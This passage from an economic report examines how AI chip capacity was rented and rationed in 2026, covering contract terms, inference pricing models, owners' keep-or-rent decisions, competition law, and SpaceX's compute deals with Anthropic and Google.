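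SemiAnalysis reported on 4 December that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 (a version Nvidia sells in large, tightly connected racks) fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that SemiAnalysis attributes the drop to new supply. The US rule left about 300 megawatts of capacity in need of new tenants. An Nvidia programme with several neoclouds is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. 600 megawatts would run nearly 290,000 GB300s, at SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 24,000 per 50 megawatts. SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, is building 3 gigawatts of infrastructure and plans to offer some of that on short contracts too.

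The shortage isn't over for everyone. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips without fast networking, and still rising steeply for large, fast ones. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports a lower threshold from the investor Gavin Baker, who said companies looking for at least 1,024 connected chips could not find enough even when they offered more than November prices. Both men have an interest in high rents, since Musk's company rents out chips and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. But Musk was also trying to rent GB300s to run SpaceX's Grok models, and would take only chips that were already running, which is some evidence that large clusters available immediately are still scarce.

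A cloud company can't fix a shortage quickly by ordering more hardware. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so an order placed in late November 2026 would arrive between late May and early September 2027.

### Contract length decides who is served first

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by the length of the contract, and different buyers dominate each part:

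| Length of rental | Usual buyers | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand, spot and anything under three months | Small users, and larger ones topping up | A posted price for whatever is left over |
| Three months to about three years | AI start-ups, smaller labs and ordinary companies | A negotiated price, often with some prepayment |
| Four to five years | The largest AI labs, sometimes through a hyperscaler | Clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s or more |

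Neoclouds prefer the longest contracts. One 50-megawatt deal rents out as many chips as 375 customers who want 64 each, with far less work for the sales staff. A long contract also helps a neocloud borrow. Lenders can expect rent for the whole life of the loan, so they worry less about what chips will rent for in 2030.

A buyer's credit standing matters so much because a lender who relies on five years of rent needs to believe the tenant will still be paying in year five. Even some AI labs don't have strong enough credit alone, so a hyperscaler often signs the lease and passes the chips on to the lab, keeping a share of the revenue in return for its guarantee. A hyperscaler has no reason to do this for a firm that wants five machines.

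Buyers with weaker credit can pay part of the bill in advance, which protects the provider if the buyer fails. In early 2026 some smaller labs and start-ups agreed to contracts of more than four years with over 20% paid up front, terms that SemiAnalysis had rarely seen before. With 20% due up front, a firm with $1 million a year to spend would owe $800,000 on the first day of a four-year contract. It may well not have that much cash, even if it could pay the rent every month.

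Minimum order sizes can also exclude buyers. By April some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented out single machines. Providers could also choose start and end dates that suited them, so a small customer who needed chips for a particular six weeks had little to offer them.

Long contracts made short ones scarcer. 华尔街见闻, citing SemiAnalysis's research, reports that large labs and hyperscalers, which can borrow more easily than others, took nearly all new chips on five-year deals for most of 2026. Very few deals were made for terms under three years. Large labs also took shorter contracts when their own clusters weren't ready, and renewed old H100 and H200 contracts that would otherwise have returned chips to the market. Small actors therefore had to compete with large labs even for four-year-old hardware.

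### The search for 64 chips

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis tested the market by looking for 64 H100s or H200s, Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which would fill eight machines. Half the providers it asked had sold out, and most had no Hopper chips coming off contract.

SemiAnalysis doesn't report how many providers it asked. It also benefits from talk of a shortage, because it helps AI labs find chips, arranges some deals itself and sells market data to investors. But it talks to more than a hundred market participants every month, so it has much better contacts than a typical small buyer. If it struggled to find eight machines, a company without those contacts would probably have struggled more.

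However, half the providers were not completely sold out, so a persistent buyer might have found capacity by accepting a different chip, a later date or a longer contract. The search shows that 64 Hopper chips were hard to get on reasonable terms, not that they were impossible to get.

Some buyers rented chips from other tenants. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers dividing up clusters they had rented and subletting the parts. Scarcity had raised rents, so customers with older contracts could profit by charging subtenants the current rate.

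By December, some tenants had more capacity than they needed and were subletting it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say that AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out spare servers. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) describes one seller, a well-known start-up that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. It is reselling because it has to pay for its servers even when it isn't training anything. Subletting suits small buyers, since a tenant whose chips will be idle for six weeks has more reason than a neocloud to accept a six-week customer. But the subtenant depends on the original tenant's contract as well as their own, and may have to leave when the original tenant starts its next training run.

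### Why price does not clear the market

Providers of on-demand rental usually set a price and leave it alone for long periods, even as the share of their chips in use goes up and down. They raise it only once every chip is busy and they expect customers to keep renting at the higher rate. The posted price therefore stays flat for months and then jumps, often after contract prices have already moved. In a textbook market, a shortage would push the price up until demand matched supply, and anyone willing to pay that price could get a chip. With on-demand rental, a buyer willing to pay 30% more during a shortage usually can't get a chip by offering the extra money.

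Customers also make shortages worse by keeping chips they aren't using. Keeping an idle eight-H100 machine for a month costs about $16,000 at $2.74 per chip-hour. If a company gives it up and then can't get another for four months, the delay to a product could easily cost more than that. Keeping the machine is sensible for each company, but it leaves some chips idle while other people search for them. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that on-demand customers were keeping their chips despite price increases. Cloud companies similarly bought hardware early because they expected prices to rise, which pushed prices up further.

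The market-clearing price might have been very high. If AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, as SemiAnalysis estimates, rents would have to rise a great deal before many customers cut back. That range is rough and partly reflects the firm's enthusiasm for its own AI tools. If the true return is even half as high, letting prices rise freely would have helped small actors with one valuable problem and priced out those with many ordinary ones.

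### Error messages and usage limits

Microsoft's Azure rations capacity by refusing requests. A customer picks a type of machine and a region, and Azure either starts the machine or returns an error. Foley (2026), an analyst who covers Microsoft, names the two errors customers see when capacity is short in *Compass Point*. "AllocationFailed" means that Azure couldn't find room for the machine. "OverconstrainedAllocationRequest" means that no available hardware met all of the customer's conditions at once, such as a particular size in a particular location. Foley writes that customers then have options, "but not necessarily many good ones". They can try another region, another machine or another day, but they can't bid more for the machine they wanted. Someone who shuts down a machine overnight to save money may get the same error in the morning, so Azure customers also have a reason to hold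 on to machines they aren't using.

The shortage extends beyond AI chips to Azure's machines in general. In *Azure capacity constraints in Europe*, Kinane (2026) expects limits in Europe to last for years, with Microsoft's North Europe region worst affected. Around the end of September, Microsoft announced higher prices for older types of machine, and for selected machines and storage in some regions. So Microsoft does use price to manage demand, but it announces the changes in advance, which doesn't help a customer who gets an error today. Microsoft's own products also need capacity in the same data centres.

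Companies that sell tokens ration capacity with rate limits and queues. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation after a rush of users, and in August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits for Claude subscribers, partly because some people were running its coding tool around the clock. These companies have tended to give new accounts low limits and raise them as the customer spends more. Low starting limits can matter more than price to a small actor with a sudden need.

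Some sellers let customers pay more for a better place in the queue or less for a worse one. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) examined the options listed on 31 October 2026 on a large model router, a service that passes requests to many providers. Batch service, which usually promises an answer within a day, had a median price of half the standard rate. So did "flex" service, which may be slow or unavailable at busy times. Priority service cost twice the standard rate. These ratios stay the same whether the provider's chips are busy or idle.

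### What a spot market for inference could change

Fixed discounts don't suit demand that varies widely by the hour. On one public marketplace that Zhu studied, customers used 2.6 times as many tokens in the busiest hour as in the quietest. A provider can't load a large model onto new chips fast enough to meet a sudden rush, so it keeps enough chips ready for the peak. With that daily pattern, a fleet just big enough for the busiest hour would be 69% used on average. A buyer can therefore hit a rate limit in the evening even though chips will be idle by morning.

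Zhu, an engineering researcher at New York University, models a provider that sells the same AI model in two ways. Interactive customers pay a fixed price and get a guaranteed speed. The provider can pause patient customers' work, as long as it finishes by a deadline, and can change their price every 15 minutes. Interactive work takes more capacity per token because the replies have to be fast. In Zhu's examples, serving one more interactive token means giving up between 1.24 and 1.51 patient ones.

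To find the best price for patient work, Zhu assumes that what buyers would pay is spread evenly between zero and the interactive price $\pi$. At a price $p$, a share $1 - p/\pi$ of them will buy. If each token costs the provider $C$ to serve, its profit is proportional to

$$(p - C)\left(1 - \frac{p}{\pi}\right)$$

and is highest when the price is halfway between the cost and the interactive price:

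$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + C)$$

When chips are idle, $C$ is only the cost of electricity, which is tiny, so the best price for patient work is almost exactly half the interactive price. That matches the usual batch discount, although Zhu warns that this depends on the assumption about buyers. When chips are busy, $C$ also includes the value of the other work they could do. In Zhu's example, the large model costs $3.00 per million interactive tokens, and patient work should cost about $1.50 in quiet hours and $1.80 at the evening peak.

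Deadlines matter because a provider can save the work for a cheaper hour. If $W_t$ is the set of periods between a job's arrival at time $t$ and its deadline, the relevant cost is

$$C_t = \min_{\tau \in W_t}\left[c_\tau + \mu_\tau + h(\tau - t)\right]$$

where $c_\tau$ is the cost of electricity per token at time $\tau$, $\mu_\tau$ the extra value of capacity when chips are scarce, and $h$ the cost of making the customer wait one more period. The provider looks for the cheapest moment before the deadline and passes on half the saving. On a busy simulated day, the peak price of patient work on a medium-sized model was 78% of the interactive price with a 15-minute deadline, 68% with an hour and 53% with four hours. With an interactive price of $0.80 per million tokens, someone who could wait four hours would pay $0.42 instead of $0.62.

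Zhu then simulated a week on a fleet of 512 chips serving three models. A model launch doubled demand for the large model midweek, and the grid operator made the provider cut its power use for two hours on Friday. The software that set prices and moved chips between models earned 7.4% more profit than a fixed half-price discount with a well-chosen rate limit. That was 93% of the improvement possible with perfect forecasts. The provider also completed more patient work and kept its promises to interactive customers, and patient buyers were better off overall.

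They must have gained mostly from getting more work done, and from peak capacity going to the people who value it most instead of to whoever got in before the rate limit. Lower prices can't be the main reason, because in Zhu's formula the patient price is never below half the interactive price, and they already pay half price for batch work. Prices would fall further if providers competed on an open exchange, because each would then sell whenever the price covered its cost $C$. In quiet hours, that price could be far below half the interactive price.

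Interactive customers could gain as well, because a provider that can sell leftover capacity to patient buyers loses less by keeping extra chips ready. In one of Zhu's calculations, this cut the chance of interactive demand exceeding the provider's capacity from 5.8–7.7%, depending on the model, to 3.0–4.0%. But price swings would spread between models. A 50% rise in peak interactive demand for the large model raised the price for patient buyers of both smaller models by 31%, though the smaller models' users had not changed their behaviour.

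None of this would have helped much in the spring shortage. Interactive work occupied about half of Zhu's simulated fleet on average, so there was nearly always a cheap hour before the deadline. When a whole market is short of capacity for months, $\mu_\tau$ is high in every hour that a customer could wait for, so the price approaches the full interactive rate and waiting saves very little. Zhu also simulated a single provider with no competitors, so the 7.4% is best read as a sign that current pricing wastes some capacity.

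### Is there always enough for a small buyer?

A small actor buying tokens usually doesn't need to worry about shortages, because they want so little that some provider can fit them in. In Zhu's simulated fleet, eight chips running the large model serve 133 interactive users at once, at 30 tokens a second each. The person with $10,000 who wants one long run would use less than 1% of those eight chips' capacity. A frontier model may need more hardware, but the person's share would still be tiny.

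The person is more likely to run into an account limit than a shortage of chips. If a provider allowed a new customer two million tokens a day, a 100-million-token run would take 50 days, even with idle chips in the data centre. The person can reduce this risk by opening accounts early with more than one provider. They can also pay for priority, which at twice the standard rate would raise the cost of the run from $1,500 to $3,000, still within budget.

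Batch service is half the price but suits this job badly because it is meant for many separate requests, each returned within a day. A long run of 100 requests, each building on the previous answer, could take 100 days in the worst case. Batch capacity is much more useful for many separate attempts, but these help newer models less.

The argument from small size is much weaker for someone who wants a whole machine, perhaps for privacy. A machine isn't divisible in the same way, some large neoclouds had stopped renting single ones by April, and on-demand chips had sold out. SpaceX also charged small renters more. Until late November, it was quoting $15 to $15.50 per chip-hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, while its largest customers paid roughly $10 to $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. That was a premium of 25% to 55%, but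 SpaceX has since cut its small-cluster price to the same $10 to $12.

The firm with $1 million a year had the most trouble getting capacity in the spring. Its budget pays for about 40 H100s, fewer than the 64 that SemiAnalysis struggled to find. It needs a contract for that many, but the order is too small to make a provider want its business. Its customers also tend to be active at the same hours as everyone else's, so it can't leave much of its work until night.

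Buying tokens would have protected the firm better. The 67 billion closed-model tokens it could afford in a year average about 2,100 a second, roughly half of what eight chips produce in Zhu's fleet. With an open-weight model, it could also have switched hosts when one had no spare capacity. But hosts that rent their chips face the same shortage, so they may all raise prices or tighten limits at the same time. The firm could reasonably rent machines for its steady workload and buy tokens for the peaks.

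By December the firm's position was much better. It doesn't need a large, fast cluster, so it can rent where prices are falling and choose between new one-year contracts and start-ups' spare servers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. A firm that expects to need chips through 2027 has good reason to sign a contract now, while sellers are willing to negotiate, because on-demand access proved unreliable in the spring.

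The lab that spends $1 billion a month can rent clusters that smaller buyers can't. At $10 per chip-hour, a cluster of 48,000 Blackwell chips costs about $350 million a month, so the lab could rent nearly three of them, and providers would compete for a five-year contract of that size. But it can't easily get a big cluster immediately. In early December, buyers could reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027, while SpaceX, which has one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world, was still publicly asking for chips that were already switched on. The lab therefore has to predict its needs months or years ahead. If its estimate is too low, it has to compete with the firm for the remaining capacity, though it usually gets it.

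## Why would an owner of chips rent them out instead of using them?

In the spring of 2026, when small buyers struggled to find even eight machines, SpaceX rented a large block of chips to Anthropic, a competitor in AI models. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at the time, according to a passage of its stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026). It could presumably have used the rented chips itself, but keeping them would have made sense only if that use was worth more than the rent.

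### The keep-or-rent rule

An owner should keep a chip only while the next hour of internal use is worth more than the rent, less any harm from strengthening a rival. Suppose the owner ranks the possible uses of its chips from best to worst. If it keeps a share $x$ of its chips, let $v(x)$ be the hourly value of the least useful chip it keeps, $r$ the rent and $h$ the harm per rented hour. The owner keeps chips as long as

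$$v(x) > r - h$$

Suppose internal value falls linearly from $12 an hour for the first chip to $2 for the last, so $v(x) = 12 - 10x$, where $x$ is the share of chips the owner keeps. If the rent is $5 an hour and the harm is $0.50, renting out a chip is worth $4.50 an hour to the owner. Internal value falls to $4.50 at $x = 0.75$, so the owner keeps 75% of its chips and rents out 25%.

If the owner had 100,000 chips, it would rent out 25,000 and collect $125,000 an hour, or about $1.1 billion a year. It would otherwise use all of its chips itself and produce an average of $7.00 per chip-hour. Renting out a quarter of them would raise the average to $7.31, an extra $274 million a year.

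The purchase price doesn't appear in the rule because the owner has already paid it. The relevant cost is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative the owner gives up. SemiAnalysis estimates that running a B200 costs a large owner about $1.73 an hour. If renting out the chip would earn $4.50 an hour after allowing for harm, using it for an internal project worth $3 an hour leaves the owner $1.50 an hour worse off, even though the project is worth more than the running cost.

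This narrows the difference between owning and renting. A lab with the same list of uses and no chips would keep renting until another chip was worth only $5 an hour to it. By then it would be renting 70% as many chips as the owner has, while the owner uses 75% of its fleet. If the lab can raise the money and find the chips, the two companies run nearly the same amount of compute, although the owner ends up much richer.

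Owners can't measure $v(x)$ directly. A product may lose money on each hour of chip time now and still win customers who stay for years, and research may produce nothing or a much better model. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it allocates scarce chips to get the most long-term value from all its businesses, rather than to maximise cloud revenue alone. An owner can also cite long-term value to justify a favourite project, so companies probably keep some chips that they should rent out under the rule.

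### What shifts the balance

Small changes in the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Change to the base example | Share kept | Share rented out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| Rent rises to $7 | 55% | 45% |
| Rent falls to $3 | 95% | 5% |
| No harm from rivals | 70% | 30% |
| Harm rises to $3 | 100% | 0% |
| First chip is worth only $8 | 58% | 42% |

The last row describes an owner whose own products are weak. Meta may be one, since *Meta прагне перетворити надлишкові потужності штучного інтелекту на гроші* (Сизов, 2026) reports little outside demand for its models. *Zuckerberg* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that selling compute "makes sense", but also points out that cloud services have lower margins than Meta's main business and that Meta has never run a cloud business. The $r$ in the rule should therefore be the rent minus the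 costs of running a rental business, which will be higher for a newcomer than for an established cloud provider.

Debt and losses push owners toward renting because rent arrives every month, while research earns money later, if at all. Suppose using a chip for an hour of research today is expected to earn $6 in two years. A company that can borrow at 10% values that at $4.96 now, just above the $4.50 it would get from renting. A company that has to pay 20% values it at only $4.17 and would do better to rent the chip out. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* connects SpaceX's rental deal with Anthropic to the $2.469 billion that SpaceX's AI business lost in a single quarter. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, before the cost of running the data centre.

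An owner should rent out the chips whose rent most exceeds their value to the owner, which may not be the ones that earn the highest rent. Suppose an owner mostly trains large models. A B200 in a fast cluster might rent for $9.52 an hour but be worth $11 for training, while an H100 on a slower network might rent for $2.95 and be worth only $1 to the owner. The owner should keep the B200 and rent out the H100. It could even rent out old chips while renting new ones from somebody else.

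Uncertain demand is harder to analyse because it affects the length of the contract as well as the number of chips. Suppose a chip's internal use next year is equally likely to be worth $9 an hour or $2. The average is $5.50, so the owner would need more than $6.00 to rent it out for the whole year, once the $0.50 of harm is included. But if the owner can take the chip back whenever its own demand turns out to be high, it should accept any rent above $2.50 in the meantime. At a rent of $5, the three choices compare as follows:

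- Renting for the full year brings in $4.50 an hour after harm.
- Keeping the chip brings in $5.50 on average.
- Renting with a right to take the chip back brings in $6.75 on average, because the owner gets $9 in the good case and $4.50 in the bad one.

An owner that is unsure how many chips it will need has good reason to rent some out cheaply and keep the right to cancel. The tenant pays less but loses the chips when the owner most wants them back.

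Owners also worry that rents will collapse and leave them with chips nobody wants, which makes long contracts attractive. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customers had already committed to many of its new GPUs for most of their useful lives. In July it said it could also protect itself against a glut by slowing its purchases of chips, which have shorter lead times than buildings, and by using spare capacity for its own applications.

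### When a refused tenant can go elsewhere

The harm $h$ depends on how much a refusal would actually hold a rival back. If the rival can rent the same chips from another company the next day, the first owner has lost the rent and prevented almost nothing. Let $H$ be the harm that a rival could do with an hour of chip time it couldn't get anywhere else, and $s$ the share of refused capacity that it manages to replace. Then

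$$h = (1 - s)H$$

If $H$ is $5 and the rival can replace 90% of what it lost, $h$ is $0.50, as in the base example. The owner would stop renting to rivals altogether only if $h$ reached $3, meaning the rival could replace at most 40% of what it lost.

$H$ is also lower when there are several owners. A stronger AI lab takes customers from every company that sells AI models, so if four owners share the losses equally, each bears a quarter of the harm. All four might be better off if none of them rented to the lab, but each would do better still by renting to it while the others refused.

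A shortage weakens this protection because a refused tenant has fewer places to go, but it also raises the rent an owner gives up by refusing. Suppose $s$ falls to 40%, which raises the harm to $3, while the rent doubles to $10. The owner then nets $7 from renting out a chip and should rent out half its fleet, provided its own uses are worth no more than before. So a shortage won't necessarily make owners hold back. That depends on which rises faster, rents or the value of keeping rivals out.

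Small actors are mostly not rivals to chip owners. The person with $10,000 and one hard problem does no noticeable harm to an owner's business. The firm with $1 million a year might compete with one of the owner's products, but with about 40 chips it's hardly a threat. An owner that can tell its customers apart should prefer these two to the lab that spends $1 billion a month, if they pay the same rent and cost the same to serve. Small buyers usually lose out because of their contract terms and credit, while the lab has to worry about an owner's motives.

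### The case for holding back

Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a supplier shuts out competitors by denying them something they need. The supplier both sells an input, such as chip time, and competes with the buyers of that input in a later market, such as AI models. Foreclosure can be total, when the supplier refuses to sell, or partial, when it charges competitors more or gives them slower delivery or worse equipment.

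Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) raises this worry about AI, arguing that whoever controls computing power can decide "whose models compete, whose startups scale" through preferential access, long-term tie-ins and opaque prices. It calls these practices "hard to observe but easy to weaponize". The essay gives no example of a cloud company refusing chips to a rival, so it is more useful as an account of how foreclosure might happen than as evidence that it does.

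Partial foreclosure is probably the more realistic danger. A landlord can overcharge a tenant by roughly what it would cost the tenant to leave. Suppose a lab leases 5,000 chips for a year, or 43.8 million chip-hours, and moving its data and rewriting its software would cost $10 million. The landlord could charge about $0.23 per chip-hour above the market rate before the lab would save money by moving. That is a nuisance for a lab paying $5 per chip-hour, but slow delivery of a cluster it needs for its next model could hurt far more.

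### The one monopoly profit reply

From the 1950s onward, economists and lawyers of the Chicago School, among them Robert Bork, argued that foreclosure, or denying rivals an input they need, rarely makes sense. They said that a chain of production contains only one monopoly profit, and that a company that controls an essential input can already collect all of it through the input's price.

Suppose one company owns every AI chip. Its own model earns $7 per chip-hour after all costs except the chip, and a rival's better model would earn $9. The owner can charge the rival $8.50 an hour, which is $1.50 more than it would make by using the chip itself, so it would lose money by shutting the rival out.

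The argument for renting to a rival is strong when the owner knows roughly how much the rival would pay, can charge that much, and wouldn't threaten its own later position by renting now. If any of these conditions fails, the owner may do better by refusing.

The owner may be unable to collect the full profit because of price regulation, or because it can't tell how much the rival's model earns. If it could charge the rival only $5 in the example above, it would rather use the chip itself and make $7, and customers would get the worse model.

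The owner may also be unable to promise exclusivity. Suppose a lab would earn $10 billion a year if it were the only one with enough chips, while two competing labs would earn $3 billion each. The owner would like to charge one lab almost $10 billion. But once that lab has signed, the owner can make another $3 billion by renting to the second. The first lab expects this and offers only $3 billion, so the owner ends up with $6 billion instead of almost $10 billion. If the owner has its own lab, or a large stake in one, it has a reason to keep the second lab out because the loss from competition would fall on the owner itself. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole developed this argument in 1990, and it fits AI fairly well, since several cloud companies own stakes in AI labs.

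In AI, the most important reason not to rent out chips is probably that the tenant could become a competitor later. A tenant can use rented chips to train a better model, win customers and eventually buy its own chips. The rent compensates the owner for an hour of chip time but may not cover the customers it loses three years later. The threat is greatest when refusing to rent would keep the tenant below the scale it needs to train a competitive model, because a fairly small number of chips then determines whether the owner has a competitor.

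So foreclosure doesn't work if many owners have chips to spare, and a single owner who can charge the full value has no reason to try it. Foreclosure is most profitable when only a few owners have suitable chips, none of them can collect everything that the tenant earns, and the tenant might replace them. The market for very large, fast clusters comes closer to meeting these conditions than the market for single machines.

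Reputation also restrains the biggest cloud companies. *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Azure took in $29.42 billion in the June 2026 quarter, close to a third of Microsoft's revenue. Many Azure customers compete with some Microsoft product, and cutting off one of them would give the rest a reason to move. An owner with only a few tenants has less to lose by cutting one off.

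### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic) using confidential documents from all five companies. It found that the cloud companies had received shares in their partners' profits or revenue, and that the AI developers had promised to spend much of the money invested in them on their partner's cloud. The developers also got discounted computing.

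Such a stake makes $h$ in the keep-or-rent rule depend on the tenant. If a rented chip earns OpenAI an extra $2 an hour and the landlord is entitled to a quarter of that, the landlord gains $0.50 an hour on top of the rent. If the landlord rents the chip to OpenAI's competitor instead, its investment in OpenAI may lose value. The FTC staff therefore warned that a cloud company might limit computing for developers other than its partner. They wrote that whether this would damage competition depends partly on what substitutes are available.

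They also described the risk that a partnership could make it expensive for a developer to use other clouds. Those clouds would then lose a large customer and might be unable to expand, which would leave less capacity for everybody else.

The documents show small companies going without chips. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but "can't commit to long term deals". Another passage contains a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using too much of the scarce supply, which encouraged hoarding. Neither passage shows a company turning away start-ups because they were competitors, and contract length and bulk discounts explain the problem well enough.

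The FTC staff did not determine whether anyone had broken the law, and apart from public information, their evidence ends in September 2024. The law firm Troutman said in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the staff report's significance remained uncertain under the Trump administration.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied cloud services as a whole. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that the CMA found Microsoft and Amazon together had up to 70% of UK customer spending, and that it criticised Microsoft's software licensing. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page says its final decision in July 2025 recommended investigating whether both companies have "strategic market status". That status would let the CMA impose rules on how they treat customers and competitors.

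In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open those investigations for the time being, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. It instead accepted non-binding commitments from the two companies on interoperability and the fees for moving data out of a cloud, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. Easier switching would reduce a provider's power to overcharge, but it doesn't help a customer that has no other provider to switch to. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* defends the decision by arguing that no single supplier has a monopoly on cloud services, since Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba also compete.

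On 8 December 2026, the EU designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, a law that imposes special duties on very large platforms. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission says it did so because the two are the largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary features that make switching difficult. It adds that the companies' investments in AI reinforce that position. They have six months to comply. According to Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complained that regulators had ignored Google Cloud's growing power.

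### Does any law oblige an owner to sell?

Competition law in the US, UK and EU generally leaves companies free to choose their customers, with narrow exceptions for companies with great market power.

US law is the most permissive toward owners who refuse to rent to rivals. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival and wouldn't sell the rival tickets even at the normal price. In *Trinko* (2004), the court described that case as near the outer limit of liability. A lab that sued a cloud company for refusing to rent to it would have to show monopoly power, which is difficult when several other companies rent out similar chips. The lab would have a better case if the cloud company had rented to it profitably for years and then cut it off, losing money by doing so. An owner that has never rented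 to rivals is safer, so the law could slightly discourage owners from starting to rent to them.

EU law is stricter with dominant companies. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company generally has to share its own infrastructure only if the company asking can't do without it, and a refusal would eliminate competition from that company and has no objective justification. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this in the 2025 *Android Auto* case, holding that access doesn't have to be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others to use, as clouds generally are. But a lab would still have to prove that the cloud company was dominant, and the cloud company could answer that it had no chips to spare, which would often have been true for most of 2026. UK law similarly bans abuse of dominance.

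The Digital Markets Act doesn't fill the gap, because its rule on fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. Its duties for clouds mainly concern things like switching and access to data. This could change, as the Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services.

A lab that loses its chips needs new ones within weeks, so even a good legal case might come too late. The CMA's investigation lasted almost 22 months, from October 2023 to July 2025, and ended with a recommendation to consider further investigations.

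### What an owner gives up

An owner who rents out chips gives up their use for as long as the contract lasts, which can be much shorter than the stated term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, almost $45 billion in total, but that either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore count on only about three months of capacity at a time, worth roughly a twelfth of that total. If SpaceX's own models quickly became popular, it could have the chips back in about three months.

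An owner that sells a chip's whole useful life in advance gives up much more control, but it can spend the income on more chips. In the base example, renting out 25,000 chips brings in $1.1 billion a year before running costs, enough to buy about 16,000 B300s at the $68,035 price given earlier. If AI progress became very fast, the owner could keep the new chips for itself.

But the owner can't take back what the tenant has already produced with the chips, such as the answer to a hard problem or the weights of a trained model.

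## What have the largest owners done with their chips in 2025 and 2026?

Most of the largest owners of AI chips have rented large blocks of them to companies whose AI models compete with their own. SpaceX's case is the best documented because both SpaceX and Anthropic, its largest tenant, had to describe the same contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Anthropic filed to do so in October.

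### SpaceX's two big tenants

SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic on 3 May 2026. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. By 12 June the deal also included part of the newer Colossus II and covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month. Either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, but could not give that notice until the first three months had passed. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) quotes both companies' filings on the deal in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

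SpaceX wanted to be able to leave quickly. On 28 May Elon Musk wrote on X that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". The SEC's staff then asked whether SpaceX had considered filing the agreements themselves, as a company must when its business depends heavily on a contract. SpaceX replied that it didn't depend on this one. It said that if Anthropic left, the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence, since this argument kept the full contracts private. But a short term suits an owner that is unsure of its own future demand.

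Google became SpaceX's second big tenant on 5 June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to the filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The deal let Google leave after a month's grace if SpaceX delivered late, or take fewer chips and pay proportionally less. Either company can leave with 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. Google also owns about 5% of SpaceX, so it benefits slightly from its own payments. A Google spokesperson called the deal "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. So even one of the world's largest chip owners can run short and have to rent.

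Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX kept growing. A draft of Anthropic's filing that Reuters saw in September put total spending at up to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). The version published on 26 October raised the limit to $120.5 billion.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Google, June terms | Anthropic, October terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | $920 million | About $3.1 billion |
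| Chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 | No number given |
| Planned end | May 2029 | June 2029 | During 2029 |
| Either side can give notice | After three months | After December 2026 | After January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Only a small part of the $120.5 billion is guaranteed. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as each initial period ended, both agreements would be over by the end of June 2027. Anthropic would pay at most $22 billion from December until then, less than a fifth of the limit. The October terms do give Anthropic more security than it had in the summer, because SpaceX can't give notice before January either.

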